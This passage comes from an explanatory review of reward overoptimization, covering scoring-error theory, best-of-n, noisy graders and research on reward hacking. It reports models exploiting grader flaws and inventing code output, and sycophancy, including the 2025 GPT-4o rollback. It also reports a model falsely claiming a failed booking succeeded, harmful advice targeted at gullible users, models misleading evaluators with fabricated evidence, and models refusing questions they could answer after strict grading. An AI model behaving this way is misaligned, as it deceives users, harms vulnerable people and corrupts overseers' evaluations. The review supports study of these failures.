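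The matching term from Li and colleagues can have a similar effect within a group. Suppose a group contains seven sound answers and one overrated answer, and the scores are divided by 0.1 before exponentiation. The overrated answer then receives 51% of that group's target. The calculation does not use the answer's reference probability, so once training has sampled the mistake, its rarity does not reduce its share of that group's target.

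## Random, consistent and extreme scoring errors

The rater in the running example overrates the same kind of answer every time. Real raters also make mistakes that follow no pattern, and optimization treats the two very differently. To compare them, write an answer's score as

score = V + X,

where V is its true value and X is the scoring error. Selecting for a high score selects for both high V and high X, so the outcome depends on how the two vary together.

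### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose the true value V and the random error X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a perfect rater, the best of 100 draws has an average true value of 2.51. With the noisy rater, scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's score averages 3.55. On average, half of that is error, which leaves a true value of 1.77. A perfect rater could achieve about as much with 16 draws. If the error's standard deviation were 3, the average true value would be 0.79. Random error reduces the gain from a given number of draws, but more draws still increase it.

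Now let V and X be jointly normal but correlated. The expected true value of an answer then changes with its score along a straight line, with slope

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(score).

Selection lowers true value only if this slope is negative, which requires Cov(V, X) < −Var(V). The rater must overrate bad answers by more than they fall short in value. This is possible only if the errors vary more than the values do. For example, if the errors' standard deviation is twice that of the values, the correlation between value and error must be below −0.5.

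The condition does not involve n, so under joint normality selection either helps at every n or harms at every n. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves the same way, because the optimal policy π* shifts average true value by (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/β. Overoptimization, where true quality first rises and then falls, therefore cannot occur under joint normality.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

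The running example departs from the normal formula at the top of the score range. Suppose sound answers have a true value of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. Over the reference policy's answers, score and value have a correlation of 0.91, and Cov(V, X) is about −0.004, far from the −0.035 at which the formula predicts harm. Yet best-of-100 lowers average true value from 0.73 to 0.42.

The correlation is a poor guide because it describes the reference policy, and optimization changes the policy. Differentiating the formula for π* shows that, as 1/β increases, average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of value and score under π* itself. This covariance is positive at first, because recognized errors score far below sound answers. It turns negative once those errors are nearly gone, at β ≈ 0.24, which is also the β with the lowest error rate.

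Even a rater whose errors average zero at every level of quality can give most of its highest scores to middling answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true value, V, is standard normal. The rater scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds a normal error with variance 4 to the scores of answers with V between −1 and 1. Suppose a second rater's errors have the same overall variance but are independent of V. Both raters' scores have a correlation of 0.52 with V. Among the 1% of answers that each rater scores highest, however, the average V is about 1.38 for the second rater and only 0.34 for the first, because nearly all of the first rater's top scores go to middling answers that received a large positive error.

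With stricter and stricter selection, independent errors would let true value rise without limit. In the other case it approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but middling answers with V near 1 need the least error to reach a very high score, so they come to dominate.)

### Light and heavy tails

The effect of very strong optimization depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), and *light-tailed* otherwise. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily small.

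Suppose the reference policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 in one answer per thousand raises the average score by about 1.5 and diverges from the reference by about 0.013 nats. One that scores above a million in one answer per million raises the average by the same amount but diverges by less than 0.00003 nats. If the reference policy's scores were standard normal instead, the first policy would diverge by about 500 nats.

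Such a policy behaves almost the same as the reference policy, apart from a few answers with enormous scores. If true value is light-tailed, so that only errors produce extreme scores, the policy's average true value is no higher than the reference policy's. This result holds whether or not value and error are independent, but it does not show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training with a fixed β would increase the divergence and might also improve true value. They are more pessimistic about capping the divergence at a fixed amount.

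The favorable theorem needs more assumptions. If value and error are independent and light-tailed, value has no upper limit, and scores are continuous, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, both conclusions also hold for filtering as the pass mark rises.

To find out which case applied to reward models of the time, the team examined a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, with Starling, 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and raise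 the average score by only about 0.02.

These measurements suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the search may have missed rarer extremes. Light tails also do not make a reward model safe. The scores in the running example never exceed 1, so they cannot be heavy-tailed, but strong optimization still fails because the largest errors fall on wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that dependence between error and value explains why quality declined under optimization in earlier experiments.

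### Tail competition in best-of-n

When every answer is either correct or wrong, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use this fact to separate the effects of small and large n. Going from one draw to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At large n, what matters is which group has the heavier upper tail. This gives four cases, or phases:

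| Which usually scores higher in a random pair? | Which dominates the highest scores? | Typical accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises |
| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls |

The running example belongs in the third row, because sound answers win most random pairs but every top-scoring answer is wrong.

If both groups' scores are normal, the third case occurs when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger standard deviation. The wrong answers' highest score catches up at roughly

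n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the means are one point apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the turning point comes at about 7 draws. If the second standard deviation is 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. A developer would therefore need very precise measurements to predict the turning point with this formula. The formula is also only a first approximation, since it ignores how often the model answers correctly.

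Yano and colleagues tested the account on simulated normal scores, where all four patterns appeared as predicted. They then used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong ones often had the larger spread, so the conditions for a decline are common. In some settings, accuracy did rise and then fall. The analysis also qualifies the warning about heavy tails, because best-of-n can keep improving on heavy-tailed scores if the correct answers have the heavier tail.

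### The rater's mistakes and the reward model's

When a reward model supplies the scores, the error X has two sources, since the rater may misjudge an answer or the reward model may wrongly predict the rater's judgment. To tell which has happened, a developer can show the rater a wrong answer that scored highly. If the rater rejects it, the reward model has generalized badly, and training it on more such judgments should help. If the rater approves it, more ratings of the same kind will only train the reward model to reproduce the rater's mistake more accurately.

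Optimization can find prediction errors that no careful person would make. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic grading. In one study, a language model judge tended to approve stock opening phrases, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". In another, training collapsed in half of the mathematics runs, and most of the wrongly approved outputs were empty.

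Averaging several ratings helps only with the part of the error that raters do not share. If each rating contains a shared error B and independent noise, the average of m ratings has error variance

Var(B) + Var(noise)/m.

In the earlier best-of-100 example, with normally distributed value and error, averaging nine ratings raises the gain from 1.77 to 2.38 if all of the error is noise. If the ratings share half of the error variance, averaging nine raises the gain to 2.01, and no number of ratings can raise it above 2.05.

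Shared error may come from common misconceptions, a tendency to favor answers that agree with the user, or working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and report no experiment. The evidence of shared error is firmer for AI judges. A study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent ones, which would imply a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges' errors.

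Averaging can even make matters worse when the shared error puts an overrated answer at the top. Suppose a batch contains 99 sound answers and one overrated answer from the running example, and every score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The overrated answer then scores highest only about 8% of the time, because the noise usually raises some sound answer's score above it. Averaging many ratings removes the noise, so the overrated answer scores highest every time.

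### Training with random grading errors

Since 2025, several teams have trained language models by reinforcement learning with graders that err in known ways. A *grader* here is whatever supplies the score, usually a program or another model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze pass-or-fail grading in which errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. They define

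J = share of correct answers approved − share of wrong answers approved.

J is the expected score of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one. If J is positive, training increases the share of correct answers, and noise mainly slows this increase. If J is zero, the scores don't push training in either direction, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. In the team's experiments with a Qwen model on programming tasks, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted.

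With a KL penalty, random errors should also lower final performance, because shrinking the expected score difference from 1 to J changes the optimal policy in the same way as raising β to β/J. This fits a study in Gupta and Joshi's survey that used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training. Random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model, although other details of the setup may explain part of the loss.

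Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and reversed the test results for some groups of answers, where a group is all the answers to one prompt. With accurate results, the model's average score on held-out problems was 0.890. Reversing 5% to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, but reversing 40% lowered it substantially. The confidence intervals include somewhat larger losses. At 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

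Reversing a whole group reverses the update, so with error rate p, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2p of its normal size, before the algorithm's other adjustments. At a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while errors in individual test results lowered it to 0.854. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, and they say their controlled experiments do not represent a grader with persistent blind spots.

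### Training with consistent grading errors

J stays constant only while the scoring errors have no pattern the policy can learn. With a pass mark of 0.5, the rater in the running example approves every sound answer and one in eleven wrong ones, so J starts at 0.91. Once training has removed the wrong answers the rater recognizes, the rater approves all the wrong answers that remain, and J falls to zero.

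Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They trained two models for 500 steps with different flaws built into the grader. The table gives the models' accuracy on a single attempt after training.

| Flaw in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
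| Approves 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. It did little harm when the grader accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but when it overrated a single word, this could destroy the ability the training was supposed to improve. Consistent rejections did much less harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving.

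The two words had different effects because of the behavior that came with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" added it to mostly correct working, and stopped improving once nearly every answer passed. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code and then made up the code's output. In further runs with three-token phrases, Egashira and colleagues found that phrases associated with worse-than-average answers led to collapse if they were common and faded if they were rare. Rare phrases associated with good answers could still spread. This matches the covariance rule, since early training strengthens whatever accompanies success.

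The consistency of the error also mattered, because the models stopped exploiting the flaw when the grader approved "python" answers only half the time. The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. Approving near misses on only one side of the right number lowered that rate but produced worse results than approving them on both sides.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern on open-ended tasks. They added a bonus to an AI judge's score when an answer had a feature such as self-praise or a particular format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exploitation generally started sooner when the feature had accompanied good answers early in training. On a health benchmark, training without a bonus raised the score from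 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

A policy must also produce the overrated answer often enough to learn from it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a judge approved every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One policy began exploiting this error at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the error.

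Some errors are fixed for each answer but have no pattern across questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports on 814 runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One grader approved an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader approved about 84% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only about 35% on new questions, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorized the grader's individual mistakes and learned nothing that carried over to new questions.

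Errors about a whole category did carry over. Several AI judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only twelve such capitals that Llama-3.1-8B already knew. With a grader that approved as many answers as an exact answer key would, Llama refused to name 5% of the former capitals it knew on new questions when the grader approved the answers about those twelve, and 90% when it rejected them.

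After training with a stricter judge, Llama could still name most of the capitals but usually refused to. It refused 98% of those it had previously named correctly, but got 94% of the refused ones right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". Overall accuracy and refusal rates were similar to those after training with equally strict random rejections. A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem, because it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers.

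## Experiments on optimizing against fallible raters

In the training experiments above, researchers built flaws into a grader and watched models exploit them. Raters also have flaws that nobody planted, such as a well-known preference for answers that agree with the user. This preference can teach a model *sycophancy*, the habit of endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive when optimization makes this habit more common, trace it to raters' comparisons, and test the theory on open reward models.

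### When optimization makes a behavior more common

Let g(y) be 1 if an answer shows the behavior in question, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 otherwise. For the optimal policy π* under a KL penalty, Shapira and colleagues prove that

share under π* − share under π_ref = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

The covariance is over the reference policy's answers, and Z is the constant from the formula for π*. The covariance rule derived earlier gives the rate of change at each strength of optimization, while this identity gives the total change. A developer can in principle estimate the total before any training by scoring answers from the reference policy.

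If the behavior has share p under the reference policy, the right-hand side becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers that show the behavior and m₀ is the average over the rest. The behavior becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀.

If the behavior is giving a wrong answer in the running example, p is 11%. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so only the average scores matter. Wrong answers average 0.27 and sound ones 0.8, so mild optimization reduces errors. At β = 0.05, m₁ is about 44 million and m₀ about 9 million, because the one wrong answer in eleven that the rater overrates accounts for nearly all of m₁. The formula then gives an increase of 27 percentage points, which matches the 38% error rate found earlier. Conversely, if a few corrections of a user's mistake score extremely high, strong optimization can reduce sycophancy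 even though agreement has the higher average score.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference policy almost never agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge has little sycophancy to amplify. This inference is safe only under mild optimization, because (m₁ − m₀)/Z can grow to about 1/p and cancel the small factor. In the running example, overrated answers rise from 1% to 99.6% at β = 0.02.

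The same identity holds for best-of-n, with the density n·U^(n−1) in place of exp(r/β)/Z.

### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

Optimization amplifies a bias that is already in the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the source of this bias in pairs of answers where one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability P, a reward model trained on unlimited data scores that answer ln(P/(1 − P)) higher than the correction, provided that a single score per answer can explain all the raters' choices. The average of this difference over all such pairs is the *mean reward gap*. If P is 60% for every pair, the gap is 0.41.

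The gap can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement, because the logarithm gives great weight to lopsided pairs. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 5% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then prefer agreement 57% of the time, but the gap is about −0.08.

When no single score per answer can explain the raters' choices, the gap is still positive if the raters' bias is large enough that the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P for these pairs, and every actual and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, raters with the same bias in every pair would have to favor agreement about 56% of the time.

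This bias can lead the same rater to reward one answer for affirming a claim and another for denying it, depending on what each user believes. Collecting comparisons from people on both sides of the issue therefore doesn't cancel it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bias. Raters may like answers that sound supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens when chatbot users rate their own conversations. The paper does not test this conjecture.

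### Scoring agreement against correction

The experiments used SycophancyEval, a set of mostly factual questions in which the user also states a belief or challenges the model's answer. In one version, the user suggests an answer but says they are unsure. In another, the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's stance and 64 that put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

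The reward models gave correcting answers the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a larger reward model did not help within this range.

The two instructions may also have produced different styles, and a reward model might prefer an encouraging tone whether or not the answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also fit the theory poorly. One example asks for the model's favorite color, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer. Favoring agreement on such prompts would not be an error.

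In the second experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. The baseline was a version of Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap, then applied best-of-n selection to the baseline's answers, using the same reward model. As n grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one.

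Part of this result is expected, because the same reward model defined the two groups and picked the winners. But a different language model, explicitly instructed to agree or correct, wrote the answers used to measure the gap. The gap still predicted the direction of change when the baseline answered without such instructions.

The baseline also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning. This result supports the theory less directly because the paper reports it only for all prompts combined.

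The reward models made the errors in these experiments. In the theory, the errors come from the people who supplied the comparisons, but nobody asked those people to judge the 128 answers. A reward model may have learned to favor agreement more strongly than its raters did.

The theory also implies that, if m₁ exceeds m₀, subtracting β ln(m₁/m₀) from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief keeps sycophancy at the reference policy's level. Of all policies that meet this condition, the corrected one is closest to the uncorrected optimum. To apply the correction, developers must know which prompts contain a false belief and have a detector of agreement that stays reliable when a model optimizes against it. Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

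### OpenAI's April 2025 rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that this and other changes together weakened the company's primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

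Before the launch, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one in a test with a small number of users, and the results looked good. But this test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. If users overrated agreeable answers during training, they would probably do so in the test as well. Automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

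The scoring errors here began with people rating answers to their own messages. They may have correctly judged how an answer made them feel at the time. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### People judging clones and optimized models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether optimization makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. One baseline was a Llama 2 model trained to imitate answers and supporting arguments on QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The other was a coding model trained to imitate reference solutions to programming problems from the APPS collection.

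The team then trained each clone with reinforcement learning. For the reading test, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's evaluations of such arguments, and a general one, trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the evaluators' habit of trying a few simple inputs.

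People judged the final outputs without knowing which model had written them. The team hired 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes for each question, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The first column of the table shows the rise in the share of outputs that evaluators approved. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong.

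| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, clone → optimized | Wrong outputs approved, clone → optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Each reading question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the optimized model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

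The clones' mistakes were often easy to see. An argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or a program might fail the first test an evaluator wrote. Optimization removed many of the mistakes that evaluators notice, leaving those they miss. Wrong arguments became more consistent, with more convincing fabricated evidence. Wrong programs often passed all of an evaluator's tests, and their tangled structure made them hard to check by reading.

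Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### A dispute over the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found serious problems with the reading experiments. The reward models saw the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% lacked the information needed to answer the question.

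Under these conditions, a correct answer scored little or no higher than a wrong one, and the model usually had no way to find the correct answer. Training could therefore do little except make the arguments more persuasive. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter almost every time, A in some runs and B in others.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used the general reward model. They provided the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason step by step. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they again withheld the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

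This is a single corrected experiment without new human evaluations. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the version with the task-specific reward, which had produced the 58.5% error rate, but that version's reward model had the same blind spot.

Wen and colleagues responded in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that truncation is common in training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long text either. They stood by their claim that the models' misleading behavior was unintended. However, their own evaluators had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to represent.

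The measurements still show that people approved more wrong answers after optimization. But the reading results come from training in which the scorer could not check the facts, so they are weak evidence about training in which it can.

The programming result is less vulnerable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

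### When only a few users are easily misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without a reward model. For ethical and practical reasons, other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The baseline was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations.

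When every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it themselves, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and rated replies highly when they encouraged it.

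The team then made only 2% of the users in the second setting vulnerable in this way. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using background information in the prompt, which described vulnerable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. In further tests, the targeting persisted even when the prompt did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

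A model that encouraged everyone would have received bad ratings in 98% of conversations, so only a model that distinguished between users could gain. Targeting vulnerable users also requires little departure from the reference policy on average. If the reference policy gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, always giving it to vulnerable users adds 9.2 nats of divergence in each of their conversations, but only 0.18 nats averaged over all users.

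Ordinary checks can easily miss this kind of error. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The model trained with that share of vulnerable users scored the same as the baseline on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data, even as three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior, though it did improve scores on standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but began discouraging users from making the trip, an error the filter could not recognize.

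The simulated ratings represent human errors, but nobody has measured how many real users would rate answers this way. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge an answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that matter on average across raters. A user's messages, however, may reveal which approach will work on that person.

### Overoptimization curves

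The experiments so far mostly compare models before and after optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead measured how quality changes during optimization. This would have required too many human judgments, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimized against the proxies and recorded the gold model's scores. The baseline was a clone trained on InstructGPT's human demonstrations.

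Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the baseline. The gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d),

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the weight on the KL penalty.) In both formulas, a determines the initial rise and b the later decline.

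For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that value, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak is at n = 100, or 3.6 nats, the gain disappears at about 14.5 nats, which would take roughly 5 million draws. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the baseline, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

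Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

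Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the strength of the two methods. When the team compared them at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although the team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

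These curves show only the proxies' errors, because the experiment counted an answer as good even if the gold model had overrated it. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot cause the declines in the curves, so Gao and colleagues concluded that at least some of the proxies' error was of another kind.

### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the largest gain that a given amount of data can support. In September 2026 they reported that the gain grows roughly in proportion to

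√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference policy.

In the theory, true quality is normally distributed across answers, with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference can then raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. Even if the data identified the best of those 2M answers perfectly, its expected quality would be only about σ√(2 ln(2M)) above average. This limit is lower when only a fraction of the answers are relevant to a particular prompt.

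More data therefore helps very slowly. If every answer were relevant, using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) would raise the second limit by 37%, from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests raising K by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons, which corresponds to roughly ten times as many draws in best-of-n.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. They used each proxy to select among as many as 8,192 answers per prompt from a small Qwen model, the baseline, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy achieved. They also reweighted the same answers by exponentiated proxy scores, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty without reinforcement learning.

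The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in peak scores when the labels were exact, and about 95–96% when random noise changed about a third of them. It clearly fit better than growth proportional to M or √M. Growth proportional to ln M was harder to rule out, and for the smallest proxy it fit about as well as the formula.

The new law mostly complements the older curves. It accounts for the early rise with √K and predicts how high the peak can be, but the formula levels off, so it does not describe the decline that follows. Aouad and colleagues note that others have found a similar rise and fall in methods that optimize for preferences without a separate reward model.

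The noise in these labels was random. If the comparisons came from a rater who always overrates the same answers, the formula would describe growth in the rater's score instead of growth in true quality.

### Cloning and optimization on the same judgments

In a direct comparison, the same people would write answers and rate them. Researchers would train one model to imitate the answers and another to maximize the ratings, then check both models' outputs against known facts at several strengths of optimization.

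None of these experiments combines a cloned baseline, examples and judgments from the same source, varied optimization strength, and known answers. Wen and colleagues come closest, because their baselines were clones and their tasks had known answers. But the examples they cloned and the judgments behind their rewards came from different sources, and their human study did not vary the strength of optimization. Gao and colleagues started from a clone and varied the strength of optimization widely, but they used a model's scores as the ground truth. The WebGPT team had both demonstrations and comparisons, but its raters followed the same procedure in the final test as in training. Williams and colleagues started from a model that had already been safety-trained.

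As a result, these experiments do not measure how often people would approve their own mistakes. In the running example, they approve one in eleven. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 30–47% of the clones' wrong outputs on the questions that both models got wrong. Those rates are not directly comparable, because the evaluators had little time, had not written the examples, and were also judging errors that the clones had introduced. If people did approve their own mistakes that often, filtering the example's answers would leave an error rate of about 3.5–5.5% instead of 1.1%.

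## Methods that limit how far ratings are optimized

In the running example, copying keeps the probability of the overrated answer at 1%, and strong optimization raises it to nearly 100%. Several methods aim for a point in between. Some cap how many times likelier any answer can become, which limits how often a rare mistake appears even if nobody has identified it. Others lower the scores of answers that look suspicious, which helps only if those answers really are overrated.

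### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as one describing how likely a person is to take each action. With q = 1, the agent imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the person might conceivably take.

If the top-rated answers have total probability q under the reference distribution, sampling only from them divides each one's probability by q and drops the rest. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so a mistake with reference probability ε rises to at most ε/q. The same reasoning limits hidden harms. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected harm of choosing from the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% has at most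 a hundred times.

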